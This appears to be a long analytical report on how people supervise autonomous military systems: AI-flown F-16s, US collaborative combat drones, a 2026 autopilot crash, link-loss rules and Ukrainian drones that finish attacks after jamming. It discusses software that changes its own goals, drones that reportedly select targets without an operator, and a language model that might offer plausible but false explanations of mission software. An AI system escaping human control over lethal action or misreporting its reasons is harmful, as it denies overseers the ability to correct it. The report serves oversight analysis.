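A guardrail needs a quantity the aircraft can measure, a way to predict how it will change, and a manoeuvre that keeps that quantity within bounds. Altitude and position meet these requirements easily. Distance from other aircraft does too if their positions are known, though Singletary and colleagues leave collision avoidance for future work.

Even a geographic limit depends on accurate navigation. When an aircraft loses satellite positioning, it has to estimate its position from its own motion, and Search gives a typical error of 0.8 nautical miles per hour or worse. After two hours of jamming, an aircraft whose computer places it exactly on its boundary could be three kilometres outside it. Designers can allow for this by widening the margin over time. Spoofing is harder to allow for, because the false position comes with no warning. Damage is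 also a problem, because a jet with a jammed control surface may be unable to fly the backup turn that the whole calculation depends on.

Software guardrails can also block a weapon's release outside a permitted area or when a friendly aircraft with a known position is in the line of fire. Holding fire is a good backup manoeuvre, but it is available only until the weapon has left the aircraft. This kind of guardrail could enforce the safe return corridors that the Defense Science Board recommended after the Patriot shootdowns.

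Engineers could define $h$ as positive when the target is lawful, but the aircraft has no instrument that measures lawfulness. Its closest substitute is the recogniser's confidence score, and the Air Force's missile recogniser still reported 90% confidence while it was failing. A guardrail that blocked every attack below 85% confidence would have let those errors through. Unlike altitude, legal status does not change gradually, so a falling $h$ would not warn the software that soldiers are about to surrender.

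Guardrails are therefore most useful for limiting the damage from a wrong label, by keeping attacks inside a small area. Someone still has to choose that area and know what is in it.

A minimum altitude of 18,700 feet is sensible on a test range, but in combat an aircraft that needs to dive to escape a missile may be safer below it. Somebody has to decide in advance who may lift the limit and when, and a supervisor whose radio is jammed can't lift it during the attack.

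### From the test range to combat

The September 2023 dogfights were demanding to fly, but they left out most of what makes combat confusing. Search writes that the X-62A lacked real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. The agent received the other F-16's data directly, so it did not have to find the aircraft. That data came in fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors can produce megabits every second. Radar can give ambiguous ranges and speeds, infrared cameras can lose an aircraft that barely stands out against the sky, and warning receivers can report threats that don't exist. The human opponent was trying to win, but followed the same training rules as the agent in airspace that both sides knew.

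The X-62A also had unusually close supervision from two trained test pilots, who watched one aircraft from inside it. They could see the sky, feel the aircraft move and supervise it without a radio link. A fighter pilot in charge of several unmanned jets has none of these advantages and much less time for each jet. The pilots at Edwards also never had to intervene in the dogfights, so those flights don't show that they would have rescued the aircraft in time. Kendall accepted that people could supervise the AI but doubted that intervention would work in a real fight, saying "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose." He was talking about losing the dogfight, though, and a supervisor should accept that loss if they think the target is friendly.

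More recent tests have filled some of the gaps. In a project called Have Remy, the AI took control when it detected a simulated missile launch and flew the evasive manoeuvre while the safety crew stood by, according to Army Recognition. In HAVE HEAT, which the school flew in April 2026, agents used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The use of a real sensor answers part of Search's criticism. However, the Air Force has not published how many attempts failed or whether the T-38 tried to get away, and a single jet in clear desert air is one of the easiest targets for an infrared sensor. The X-62A is due to get a new radar next.

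DARPA has moved on to a harder programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), in which several aircraft fight together from beyond visual range. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements* lists the problems the programme will address, including real sensors, changing conditions and uncertainty, and describes them as "previously avoided" in research. An ACE agent knew where its opponent was, but an AIR agent will have to estimate this from incomplete data and account for how wrong its estimate could be. That could help with the false confidence that undermined the missile recogniser, if the estimates remain accurate in unfamiliar conditions.

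AIR will use F-16s from another Air Force programme, VENOM, which is converting six of them for autonomy tests. VENOM aircraft were flying such tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in June 2026, with people supervising in a role DARPA calls "on the loop". Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland, who manages AIR, told Shephard for its article *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* that the programme plans to move from single aircraft to several at once. DARPA then intends to transfer the software to an unmanned combat aircraft, which will have no safety pilot to switch the software off.

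## Fighter pilots directing the US Air Force's unmanned jets

American fighter pilots will direct unmanned jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs). The two designs in the first batch are General Atomics' YFQ-42A Vengeance, which first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury, which first flew that October. *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that both companies won production orders in June 2026.

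The Air Force wants 100 to 150 aircraft in this batch, according to C4ISRNET's *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports a longer-term plan for 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in all. None is in operational service yet.

The Air Force buys mission software separately from the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* describes two layers of software. Flight software, which includes the autopilot, handles basic flying. Mission software turns a person's broad instructions into manoeuvres and passes them to the flight software. A government standard for connecting the two should let one company's mission software run on another company's jet. The U.S. Air Force briefing *Collaborative Combat Aircraft* reports that software from Shield AI, RTX and Anduril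 has flown on CCAs.

This lets the Air Force replace a poor program without replacing the jet, but supervisors have more to learn. Two airframes and three programs make six pairings, and two jets that look identical may behave differently. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the Experimental Operations Unit, the squadron working out how to use the aircraft. He says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* that the programs and platforms are "not equal" and that his airmen will have to find the strengths of each.

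### From an order to a manoeuvre

The Air Force's briefing says people will "battle manage" CCAs rather than fly them. Their orders may resemble those in a February 2026 test, in which an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone that stands in for CCA. Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026) lists three kinds of task: flying to set points, holding a patrol and making simulated attacks on aircraft.

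To order a patrol, the pilot chooses an area and sends the order over a data link. The mission software works out the path, including when and in which direction to turn, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces. The drone sends tactical messages back to the fighter, so the pilot can follow the patrol and change the order. But because the software chooses the individual turns, the pilot may not learn of an odd one until the aircraft has started it.

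In War on the Rocks' *A Rulebook for Surprises*, a test pilot who has supervised one of these aircraft expects that software could eventually run a whole flight, from engine start to the return to base, "except for target selection and weapon employment". That is stricter than ordinary approval control, since a person would choose the target as well as approve the attack. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the Experimental Operations Unit's director of operations, has also mentioned a button he pushes "to say 'target'".

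The same article lists the timing of weapon release among the tasks that agents (the mission programs) might perform. The two statements are compatible if the pilot picks the target and orders the attack, and the software then chooses when to fire. The aircraft might spend a minute getting into position after the pilot's decision. If a friendly jet crossed its path during that minute, the pilot would need a working link and enough spare attention to cancel the attack. The Air Force has not publicly described what the pilot sees before pressing the button, or how long the order stays valid.

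### Controls in the cockpit

In the first public trial with an F-22, on 21 October 2025, the pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 over a Nevada test range, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025). General Atomics paid for the demonstration. Lockheed Martin (2025), which makes the F-22 and led the test, called such interfaces "simple and intuitive".

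Michael Atwood of General Atomics had been less enthusiastic the year before. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* quotes him as saying that when he flew in a jet with a tablet, "it was really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons and think about a second aircraft. John Clark, who then ran Lockheed's advanced projects division, thought tablets might be the fastest way to start experimenting but not the final answer. These remarks deserve more weight than the press releases because both men worked for companies that were developing tablet controls.

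For the February 2026 flight, General Atomics used an interface called Bashi, made by Autonodyne. The public account doesn't establish that this was a move from a tablet to a built-in display, as some have taken it to be. Air Force Times doesn't mention a tablet or describe a cockpit screen, and it places the pilot's interface aboard the drone, presumably by mistake. A built-in display could show the drone on the same map as everything else and spare the pilot a second screen, but the pilot would still have the harder problem Atwood described of keeping track of another aircraft in a different place.

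Both of those flights used the stand-in drone, and the accounts come largely from the companies. The first official test of a fighter pilot directing an actual CCA came in early October 2026, when an F-22 pilot gave one YFQ-44A broad tactical orders, which the drone's software carried out as manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. CCAs had flown beside crewed fighters during the summer, but D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, notes that those fighters weren't controlling them. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* reports that the Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, the tasks or the software. The flight shows that a pilot's orders can reach the aircraft and produce a response, but not how often the response was the one the pilot wanted.

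It also involved only one drone. In the simulator experiments, performance fell once people were busy more than 70% of the time. If flying the fighter takes half of a pilot's attention, 20% is left before that threshold. In the earlier capacity formula example, that is enough for one aircraft, and only if it is trouble-free.

Software that coordinates several drones could let a pilot move the whole group with one order, though the pilot would still have to choose each target. Stassis (2026) reports in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Shield AI's Hivemind program flew CCAs in formation in November 2026 and used tactics for fighting beyond visual range.

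No public study has measured the workload of pilots who direct CCAs. Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, says that in simulated battles pilots with CCAs soundly beat pilots without them and lose no crewed fighters. These results are encouraging about the aircraft's military value, but Kendall gave no figures, and a side can win even if its pilots overlook their drones' mistakes. Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors* reports that Army Major General Cain Baker said multiple tablets and data feeds overload helicopter pilots. He wants drones that can avoid a threat without alerting the crew to every sighting.

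Staff in a command centre could also control the unmanned jets. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* recommends control from the cockpit when a mission needs quick changes, and from a command centre when many aircraft have to act together. A command centre has more people, who do not also have to fly a fighter. But it is farther away, so it would depend more on long-distance links that an enemy will try to jam.

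### Missile tests, exercises and training

Both designs have fired a missile. The YFQ-44A launched an inert AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a simulated target in July 2026. In November, the YFQ-42A fired one from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert at a "digital target", which exists only as data (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). These tests can show that the missile leaves the aircraft safely and that the orders and target data get through, but not whether the aircraft's sensors would find a real jet or tell a hostile one from a friendly one.

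Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, built by Boeing, has gone further. Boeing says one destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120 missile in December 2025, after people aboard an E-7A radar plane authorised the shot. This leaves approval to a crew who have a wide view of the sky and no fighter to fly, which seems sensible when a mission allows it. However, a target drone on a test range is an expected target. AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* reports that the MQ-28 also flew with American and allied aircraft in the Valiant Shield exercise in June and July 2026. Boeing's description of the aircraft as "combat capable" is a company claim, not a finding from the exercise.

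Two American YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As have flown from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, an upcoming exercise similar to that one, which concentrates on networks and command. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reported their arrival on 3 December, and no results are out yet. Bartlett, who describes the exercise as small, expects it to be the first time CCAs join older and newer fighters in a live offensive mission.

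Ground crews have had more practice. In April 2026, airmen from the Experimental Operations Unit, rather than engineers or test pilots, flew the YFQ-44A from Edwards. In a July exercise at Creech Air Force Base, they flew several sorties, refuelled the jets, loaded inert missiles and launched again, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The Air Force expects maintenance staff to launch the aircraft and several controllers to share the rest of the work by role, according to its briefing. This requires less piloting skill, but at each handover the next controller may misunderstand what the aircraft has been told to do. A misunderstanding of that kind led to the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003. The Air Force hasn't published how long the training takes, or how trainees do when the software fails.

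Jensen wants operators to be able to question a language model after a flight about what the mission software did and why. This could help them learn how the software tends to behave much faster than experience alone. But a language model can give a plausible reason unrelated to the actual cause, so its answers would have to come from recorded data that engineers can check.

### The crash of 6 April 2026

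The most serious known failure in the programme occurred on 6 April 2026, when a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off at about 1 p.m. from General Atomics' own airport in the California desert. The aircraft was destroyed, but nobody was hurt. The failure was unrelated to target recognition or tactics. In *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), General Atomics blames "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company's president said in Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* that the autopilot was newly designed and high-performance.

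An autopilot needs the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity to calculate how far to move the controls. A heavier aircraft needs more lift, so it has a higher stall speed, the speed below which the wings can't hold it up. Stall speed rises with the square root of weight, so a jet that is 10% heavier than the figure its autopilot uses will stall at a speed about 5% higher. The centre of gravity is the point where the aircraft balances. If it is farther back than the autopilot's figure, a control movement raises the nose more than intended, and the aircraft is less stable. If it is farther forward, the nose may not rise enough. Either error is most dangerous just after takeoff, when the aircraft is slow and low. General Atomics hasn't said how large the error was or in which direction.

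A supervisor would have had very little time to intervene. A jet at 300 feet that starts to sink at 50 feet per second reaches the ground in six seconds. In that time, the supervisor has to see the problem, guess that the autopilot is causing it and choose a remedy.

The available orders would probably have been useless anyway, because the autopilot would have carried out an instruction to climb or turn back using the same wrong weight. Direct control that bypassed the autopilot might have helped if somebody had been ready to use it, but there is no public account of whether the crew had that option. A runtime guardrail might not have saved the jet either, because its predictions also depend on the right weight.

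The best opportunity for human control was probably before takeoff. A ground crew could have compared the autopilot's weight and balance figures with the fuel and equipment on board, and kept the jet on the ground if they did not match. This would have required the control station to display the figures and someone to be assigned to check them. The software's error was unexpected, although it involved a familiar condition that pilots have always had to check.

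The Air Force and General Atomics investigated the mishap together, and the company changed the software. The company said "technical authorities" had endorsed the changes. Flights resumed on 20 May, the day before the announcement, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026). The public has been given the company's one-sentence explanation and the Air Force's statement of support, but not the investigation report or the tests of the new software.

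Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said the response justified accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. He is right about this fault, since losing a jet over an empty desert is much better than losing several in a war. The argument is weaker for faults that appear only in unfamiliar conditions. A weight and balance error can appear on any takeoff, but a recognition system may work on every test range and fail over the first foreign city.

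### When an unexpected move is correct

The test pilot in War on the Rocks describes an intervention that worked. In the first live flight of the common autonomy software on one of these aircraft, the agent had to hold a height and speed inside an area on the map, but it turned in an inappropriate direction. The pilot overrode it and sent the aircraft onto a heading the team had planned, to reduce the risk of a collision.

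This supervisor had a simple task to watch, a safe alternative ready and specialists on call. Even so, the pilot mainly argues that supervisors should override less often, because those who reject everything unfamiliar will lose much of the benefit of using an agent. An unexpected action by ordinary software usually means a fault, but an agent may have found a good solution that no person thought of. If part of a patrol area closes, for example, a human would probably fly along the new boundary, while an agent might cut the corner to cover more ground.

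The pilot wants the Air Force to write a manual that rates each task by how hard it is for the agent, estimates the risk as a probability, and accounts for how much attention the operator can spare. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of CCA flying manuals, but the pilot, who reviewed them, says no current guidance teaches operators to tell a clever but unexpected action from a malfunction.

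Such a manual would be valuable if anyone can estimate those probabilities, but past flights may be little help in an unanticipated environment. Judging each surprise on its merits also takes time, and the pilot's own intervention followed the older rule of overriding first. That was reasonable, since a needless change of heading does almost no harm and a collision could kill someone. The harm a wrong intervention could do seems a better guide than how strange the behaviour looks. A supervisor can let an odd patrol route continue while trying to understand it, but should stop an odd attack at once.

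### When the link fails

Most unmanned aircraft follow a fixed list of actions after they lose contact. This makes them predictable, but those actions may not suit the situation. According to a U.S. Air Force accident report, an MQ-9, a remotely piloted drone, had just touched down and its pilot had moved the throttle to idle. Three seconds later the link failed, and the drone automatically applied full power and took off again. The link returned six seconds after the drone left the runway, and control passed straight back to the pilot, whose throttle lever was still at idle.

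The automatic go-around was reasonable, and so is the general idea of giving control back to the pilot. The problem was doing both within seconds without checking that the pilot's controls matched what the aircraft was doing. A CCA could have a similar problem with orders if it loses contact during a patrol, evades a missile and then reconnects. If it resumes the pilot's last order, it may fly straight back towards the launcher. It would be safer for the aircraft to report what it had done and keep avoiding immediate dangers while it waits for the pilot to confirm or change the order.

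The Air Force hasn't published what either CCA does when its link fails. According to an Air Force briefing, several kinds of platform may give tactical orders, so another fighter or a command centre might take over if it can still reach the aircraft. If none can, the mission software has to follow a fixed list of instructions or determine on its own whether the original plan still makes sense.

### Software that chooses new goals

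The US Naval Research Laboratory has spent years on the second approach, known as goal reasoning. Ordinary planning software looks for a new way to reach the goal it was given, while goal-reasoning software can also change the goal. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) describes a program that notices a mismatch between its predictions and its observations, looks for an explanation, forms a new goal, and decides which of its goals to pursue. A planner then works out the actions. In a naval simulator, the program did better with all of these steps than with some removed.

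For example, a jet's plan might predict 3,000 pounds of fuel at a certain point when the gauge shows 2,400. The software would consider a headwind, a leak or a faulty gauge as possible causes. A headwind might call for a shorter patrol, a leak for an immediate return, and a suspected gauge fault for checking the reading against the engine's fuel consumption. A fixed rule that sends the aircraft home at 1,500 pounds would take effect much later, when a fast leak might leave too little fuel for the return flight.

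The explanation is the weakest step, because the software can only choose among causes that its designers included. Suppose spoofing has led the jet along a longer route than its navigation system shows. If the designers left out spoofing, the software might attribute the anomaly to a headwind and keep using the false position. It would have detected a problem, which the Air Force's missile recogniser failed to do, but its response would still be wrong.

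The laboratory later applied the method to air combat. *A Goal Reasoning Agent for Controlling UAVs in Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat* (Floyd, Karneeb and colleagues, 2017) reports that the laboratory's program flew a simulated drone significantly better than a script written with expert help did. The opponents and surprises were also simulated. There is no public evidence that either CCA uses this software.

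A supervisor who may lose contact with the aircraft has to decide before takeoff which new goals it may adopt. The most useful test is to consider what would happen if the software's explanation were wrong. The table applies that test to some likely cases.

| New goal | Permit in advance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the ground or another aircraft | Yes | Seconds matter, and a needless turn costs little |
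| Evade a missile | Yes, with limits near crewed jets | Waiting for permission could lose the aircraft, but a sudden turn could cause a collision |
| Move to recover the link | Yes | A person regains control, though climbing may expose the jet to radar |
| Return to base | Yes, on an agreed route | Friendly air defences need to know it is coming |
| Look again at an unidentified object | Yes, within fuel and area limits | A second view may correct a mistake |
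| Follow a target out of the assigned area | No | Planners haven't checked who else is there |
| Finish an attack the pilot has ordered | Only for a short, stated time | The pilot can no longer cancel |
| Attack a target the pilot hasn't chosen | No | Nobody can undo a wrong explanation |

Returning to base can be dangerous, even though it looks like the safest option. A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was on its way home, and a drone whose communications have failed may also be unable to answer an identification query.

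Caution also makes the aircraft less useful in battle. If they always go home when they lose contact, an enemy can remove them from the fight with a jammer. Letting them stay and search preserves some of their value, since they can report what they found once the link returns. But they still can't attack in the meantime, so commanders facing heavy jamming will want to relax the last two rules in the table. NDTV's *US Air Force Warns AI-Powered Robot Fighters Could Surpass Human Pilots* reports that Air Force officials already expect the aircraft to start under pilots' supervision and gradually take on more independent roles.

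## Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack after losing their radio link

Ukraine and Russia both use small attack drones that can complete an attack after jamming has cut off the pilot. The pilot flies the drone by hand most of the way and picks the target, then software steers the last stretch. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes this as still the usual arrangement in June 2026. These drones provide wartime evidence of what happens when a link fails just after a person has ordered an attack, which the US Air Force's unmanned jets haven't yet faced in combat.

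### How jamming led to onboard guidance

Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters carrying explosives that a pilot wearing video goggles steers into the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, explains why radio control often fails. A portable jammer beside a tank drowns out control signals within about 200 to 300 metres, and larger jammers cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers disrupt Ukrainian drones too, and hills and buildings can block the signal. Pilots therefore often lose the link in the last seconds before impact.

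Satellite links have a similar weakness. The Hornet, a longer-range Ukrainian attack drone, communicates through a Starlink terminal, and a steep dive can break the antenna's connection to the satellites. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* attributes this account to Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment.

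Besides autonomy, both sides counter jamming by flying drones on fibre-optic cable, which War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication, describes as an earlier step in the contest between drones and jammers. A cable keeps the pilot in control until impact, but the drone has to carry and unreel it. Onboard guidance needs only a small computer and a suitable camera. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $50 to $100.

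Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, or 0.5% of its drone purchases. The analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that Ukraine's military wanted to raise the share to half in 2025. The military probably fell well short of that goal. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) reports that drones under full human control remained far more common, although one company had supplied more than 50,000 guidance modules by the end of the year. According to the newsletter Trench Art, guidance spread to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

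An FPV drone is much simpler to supervise than a combat jet. It has one pilot, one target and one explosive charge, and it doesn't come back. Its pilot has no fighter to fly and no other drones to watch, so failures have less to do with workload and more to do with the radio link.

### From target lock to impact

Drone makers told CSIS that one of the most widely used guidance systems is the VGI-9, an add-on for FPV drones. The pilot flies towards the target area while watching the video and a display of signal strength. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can set the drone to hold its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. At this stage the drone has no target and can't attack by itself.

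The pilot finds a target, confirms it by eye and locks the software onto it. The software follows the target from one video frame to the next and steers the drone towards it. The pilot can make small corrections while the radio link works, and the drone continues its attack if the link is lost.

The New York Times describes such an attack near the Russian border. One pilot had tried twice to hit a warehouse where Ukrainian troops suspected a Russian drone team was hiding, but jamming stopped both ordinary drones. Another pilot, call sign Lipa, then tried with a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by former Google head Eric Schmidt. Lipa and a navigator checked the building against a map and locked on. The Bumblebee lost its link during the descent and hit an outside wall. Another drone sent back live video of the result but gave Lipa no way to call off the attack. Nobody knew whether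 the strike had harmed any soldiers.

Lipa could have called off the attack after locking on, but not after the link failed. The newspaper also watched a test of Underdog, a module made by the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, in which the link held. The drone dived at a moving car several times, and each time the pilot took back control just before impact. A pilot can therefore stop a locked-on drone as long as the link works. Once the link fails, nobody supervises the drone, though a person did choose its target.

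How long the drone flies without the pilot's control depends on where the link breaks. At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone crosses the last 300 metres in 12 seconds. Early versions of Underdog could steer for 400 metres, or 16 seconds at that speed, and the summer 2025 version could steer for 2,000 metres, or 80 seconds. The situation has little time to change in 12 seconds, but in 80 seconds soldiers could surrender or a civilian car could pull up beside the target, and the pilot could not respond.

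### Drones said to choose their own targets

A drone with a target lock follows an object that a person has picked. Some other drones reportedly search for a type of object and attack what they find. Wood and colleagues classify both as "last mile" autonomy, but they distinguish weapons that make the final selection within limits set by people from weapons that use autonomy only when the link fails.

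Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in June 2025 in Operation Spider's Web. According to Ukraine's account in Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, drones that lost their signal followed a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when the software detected a target. Planners had chosen the bases in advance, and few civilian objects on a military airfield look like a parked bomber. The same software would be far more dangerous if it searched for lorries along a public road.

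Russia's V2U is the best-known candidate for a drone that selects targets without an operator. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. It cites the drone's behaviour in combat and a Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us that found none of the parts needed for operator control. But UNITED24 Media, citing Ukrainian military intelligence, reports that operators can take manual control through a mobile phone network, and Calibre Defence lists a radio relay among the parts the intelligence service found.

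Different batches may have had different equipment, or the analysts may disagree about what the parts were for. In either case, a powerful computer in the wreckage shows only that the drone could run recognition software, not what the software would attack or whether somebody had chosen the target before launch. A missing radio is more informative because it means nobody could have stopped that drone.

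The evidence for other systems varies just as much. DroneXL (2026) gives the Bumblebee's advertised hit rate, the Institute for the Study of War describes Russia's Tyuvik, and Tom's Hardware reports a Ukrainian officer's claims about a new version of the Shahed long-range attack drone.

| System | Evidence from examination or outside reporting | Claims by makers or officials |
|---|---|---|
| Bumblebee (used by Ukraine) | The New York Times describes a strike completed without a link. Russian specialists who took one apart found high-quality chips and the flaws of a prototype | A sales pamphlet gives a direct-hit rate above 70% |
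| Underdog (Ukraine) | A reporter watched it chase a car in an easy test | The company lists artillery, trucks and a tank among its early hits |
| VGI-9 (Ukraine) | Several drone makers told CSIS that it is widely used | It can hit targets moving at 80 km/h |
| The Fourth Law's module (Ukraine) | The company demonstrated it to CSIS on video | Dozens of manufacturers install it, and units use it at the front |
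| Hornet (Ukraine) | An analyst in a drone regiment describes its target lock | No hit rate given |
| LITAVR (Ukraine) | None reported | The defence ministry says it identifies the chosen target and steers to it |
| Tyuvik (Russia) | None reported | The developers say it attacks by itself after an operator picks the target |
| V2U (Russia) | Ukrainian examiners found a camera, a laser sensor and an Nvidia computer, but accounts of its radio conflict | Ukrainian officials and CSIS say it can select targets itself |
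| Shahed MS001 (Russia) | None reported | A Ukrainian officer says it picks the most valuable target itself |

The evidence for target lock in general is better than the evidence for most of these products. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian drone. The video shows the lock continuing after the signal failed, and the Russians had no reason to advertise a Ukrainian weapon. Conflict Armament Research investigators also found AI-enhanced weapons among downed Russian drones, according to The New York Times.

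### Hit rates

The most widely repeated figures come from CSIS's report on Ukraine, which says that autonomous guidance raises the success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The report also says that most FPV missions succeed 10–15% of the time and that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50%. These figures come from interviews, and CSIS describes no trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without guidance.

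The upper figure had appeared earlier as a forecast. In July 2024, before Ukraine used many AI-guided drones, a Ukrainian official predicted that they could hit about 80% of the time, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The later interviews may have confirmed the forecast, or people in the industry may have been repeating a familiar number.

The hit rate also depends on which flights people count. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones, loses 40 on the way to the target area, and hits with 45 of the 60 that lock on. The maker can truthfully report a hit rate of 75% of the drones that locked on, and the unit can report 45% of those launched. The 45% is the fair figure to compare with the 10 to 15% for unguided drones, which appears to cover whole missions.

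Counts from military units rarely show how much guidance helps. ArmyInform's *Hunt for “armor”* (2026) reports that one Ukrainian drone regiment flew 3,348 combat flights in February 2026 and hit 1,170 targets, about 35 for every 100 flights. The regiment didn't say how many of the drones used guidance or how many flights were attacks.

AI guidance very probably raises hit rates under jamming, since an unguided drone that loses its link before impact will usually miss. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a pilot called Mex says there was "absolutely no way" to make one 20-kilometre strike without guidance. But a hit doesn't always destroy the target. CSIS notes that the software will probably hit a tank somewhere, though not necessarily at its weakest point, and Ukrainian technicians told The New York Times that AI-guided weapons tend to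 be less accurate than those under skilled human control. A good pilot with a working link may still be the better choice.

### Errors that nobody counts

No reliable figure exists for how often these drones attack the wrong object. CSIS says Russia has kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties, but this doesn't show whether the software misidentified people, the drone got lost, or somebody sent it to a populated area on purpose.

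During the Underdog test, the cursor briefly marked the test pilot's own van as a possible target as the drone turned, and the pilot steered away. The software was working correctly. A target lock follows whatever the pilot selects and can't distinguish friendly targets from enemy ones.

Automatic correction creates another risk. Mex said the software has learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, so a pilot can mark an approximate point from two or three kilometres away and the software will adjust to the vehicle. This helps when only one vehicle is in view, but if two are close together, the software might select the wrong one, perhaps after the link has failed.

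Both sides commonly use decoys such as inflatable tanks. CSIS says in one place that AI can recognize decoys that fool the human eye, and in another that decoys fool both algorithms and people. Both claims can be true of different decoys, but without error rates commanders can't tell which kind a drone will encounter.

A one-way drone also destroys much of the evidence of its attack. If jamming cuts the video, the last pictures never reach the pilot, and the camera is lost in the explosion. Unless another drone is watching, the crew may know only that their drone locked onto a vehicle before the video cut out.

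### What an experienced pilot adds

Training on these systems can take as little as 30 minutes and rarely takes more than a day, according to CSIS. This helps an army short of people, because flying an FPV drone by hand is difficult and the software takes over the hardest part. But half an hour is only long enough to learn how to engage the target lock, and operators also need to know when to distrust it. The US Army made a similar mistake after 1991, when it cut training for its Patriot crews because the system was so automatic.

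The pilot has to judge when to hand over to the software, based on the jamming, the view and who else is nearby. Locking on early makes it more likely that the handover happens before the link fails, but a vehicle two kilometres away looks only a fifth as wide as it does from 400 metres. This gives the pilot less to identify it by and the software less to track, and the drone may fly for longer without supervision. A pilot who waits gets a better view of the target but may lose the link before locking on.

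Experienced pilots also know which scenes are likely to confuse the tracker. The New York Times notes that the Underdog test was easy because it took place in daylight, with one slow car in plain sight and no branches or power lines in the way. A target that drives behind trees or past a row of similar parked cars is harder to follow. Fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense towns also make tracking harder, according to CSIS. A pilot who has watched locks fail in such conditions can wait, choose another target or call off the attack, as long as the link works. No public study has measured how much this experience reduces errors.

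Some software now suggests targets as well as tracking them. According to the Bumblebee's sales pamphlet, as reported by DroneXL, the drone highlights soldiers and vehicles before pilots spot them. If pilots approve a highlighted shape they can't make out, the human choice that is supposed to justify the attack becomes a formality. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes the military analyst Oleksii Hetman as saying that the software compares camera images with stored examples and doesn't understand a situation as an operator does.

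### Retraining between missions

Recognition software tends to fail when conditions differ from its training data, and conditions in this war change constantly. Crews add nets and cages to their vehicles, paint them differently and build new decoys. Ukrainian developers respond by retraining their models on recent footage.

CSIS describes how a defence ministry team called Avengers organises much of this work. People label vehicles in drone video using common rules that cover details such as image resolution and season. Approved companies can then use a protected system to train models on the labelled video that matches their own cameras and flying heights. Avengers keeps separate test images, which include tanks that are camouflaged, in bushes or under anti-drone nets. The team prefers several small models to one large model because each small model has proved more accurate on its own kind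 of footage. Small models also run on cheap chips and are quicker to retrain.

The best public figure for how quickly recognition software can be adapted to new targets comes from Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type appears, Zvook's team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, then retrains the model and updates every sensor remotely. Adapting attack drones may take more or less time, and those already at the front keep their old software until somebody updates them.

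This is still offline learning, however quick it is. The process CSIS documents takes place on the ground, although CSIS sometimes writes as though the drones themselves learned from each operation. During an attack, the tracker updates its record of the target's position and apparent size, but this is new information rather than learning. Lessons from its own attack would also be of little use to a one-way drone, because it explodes at the end.

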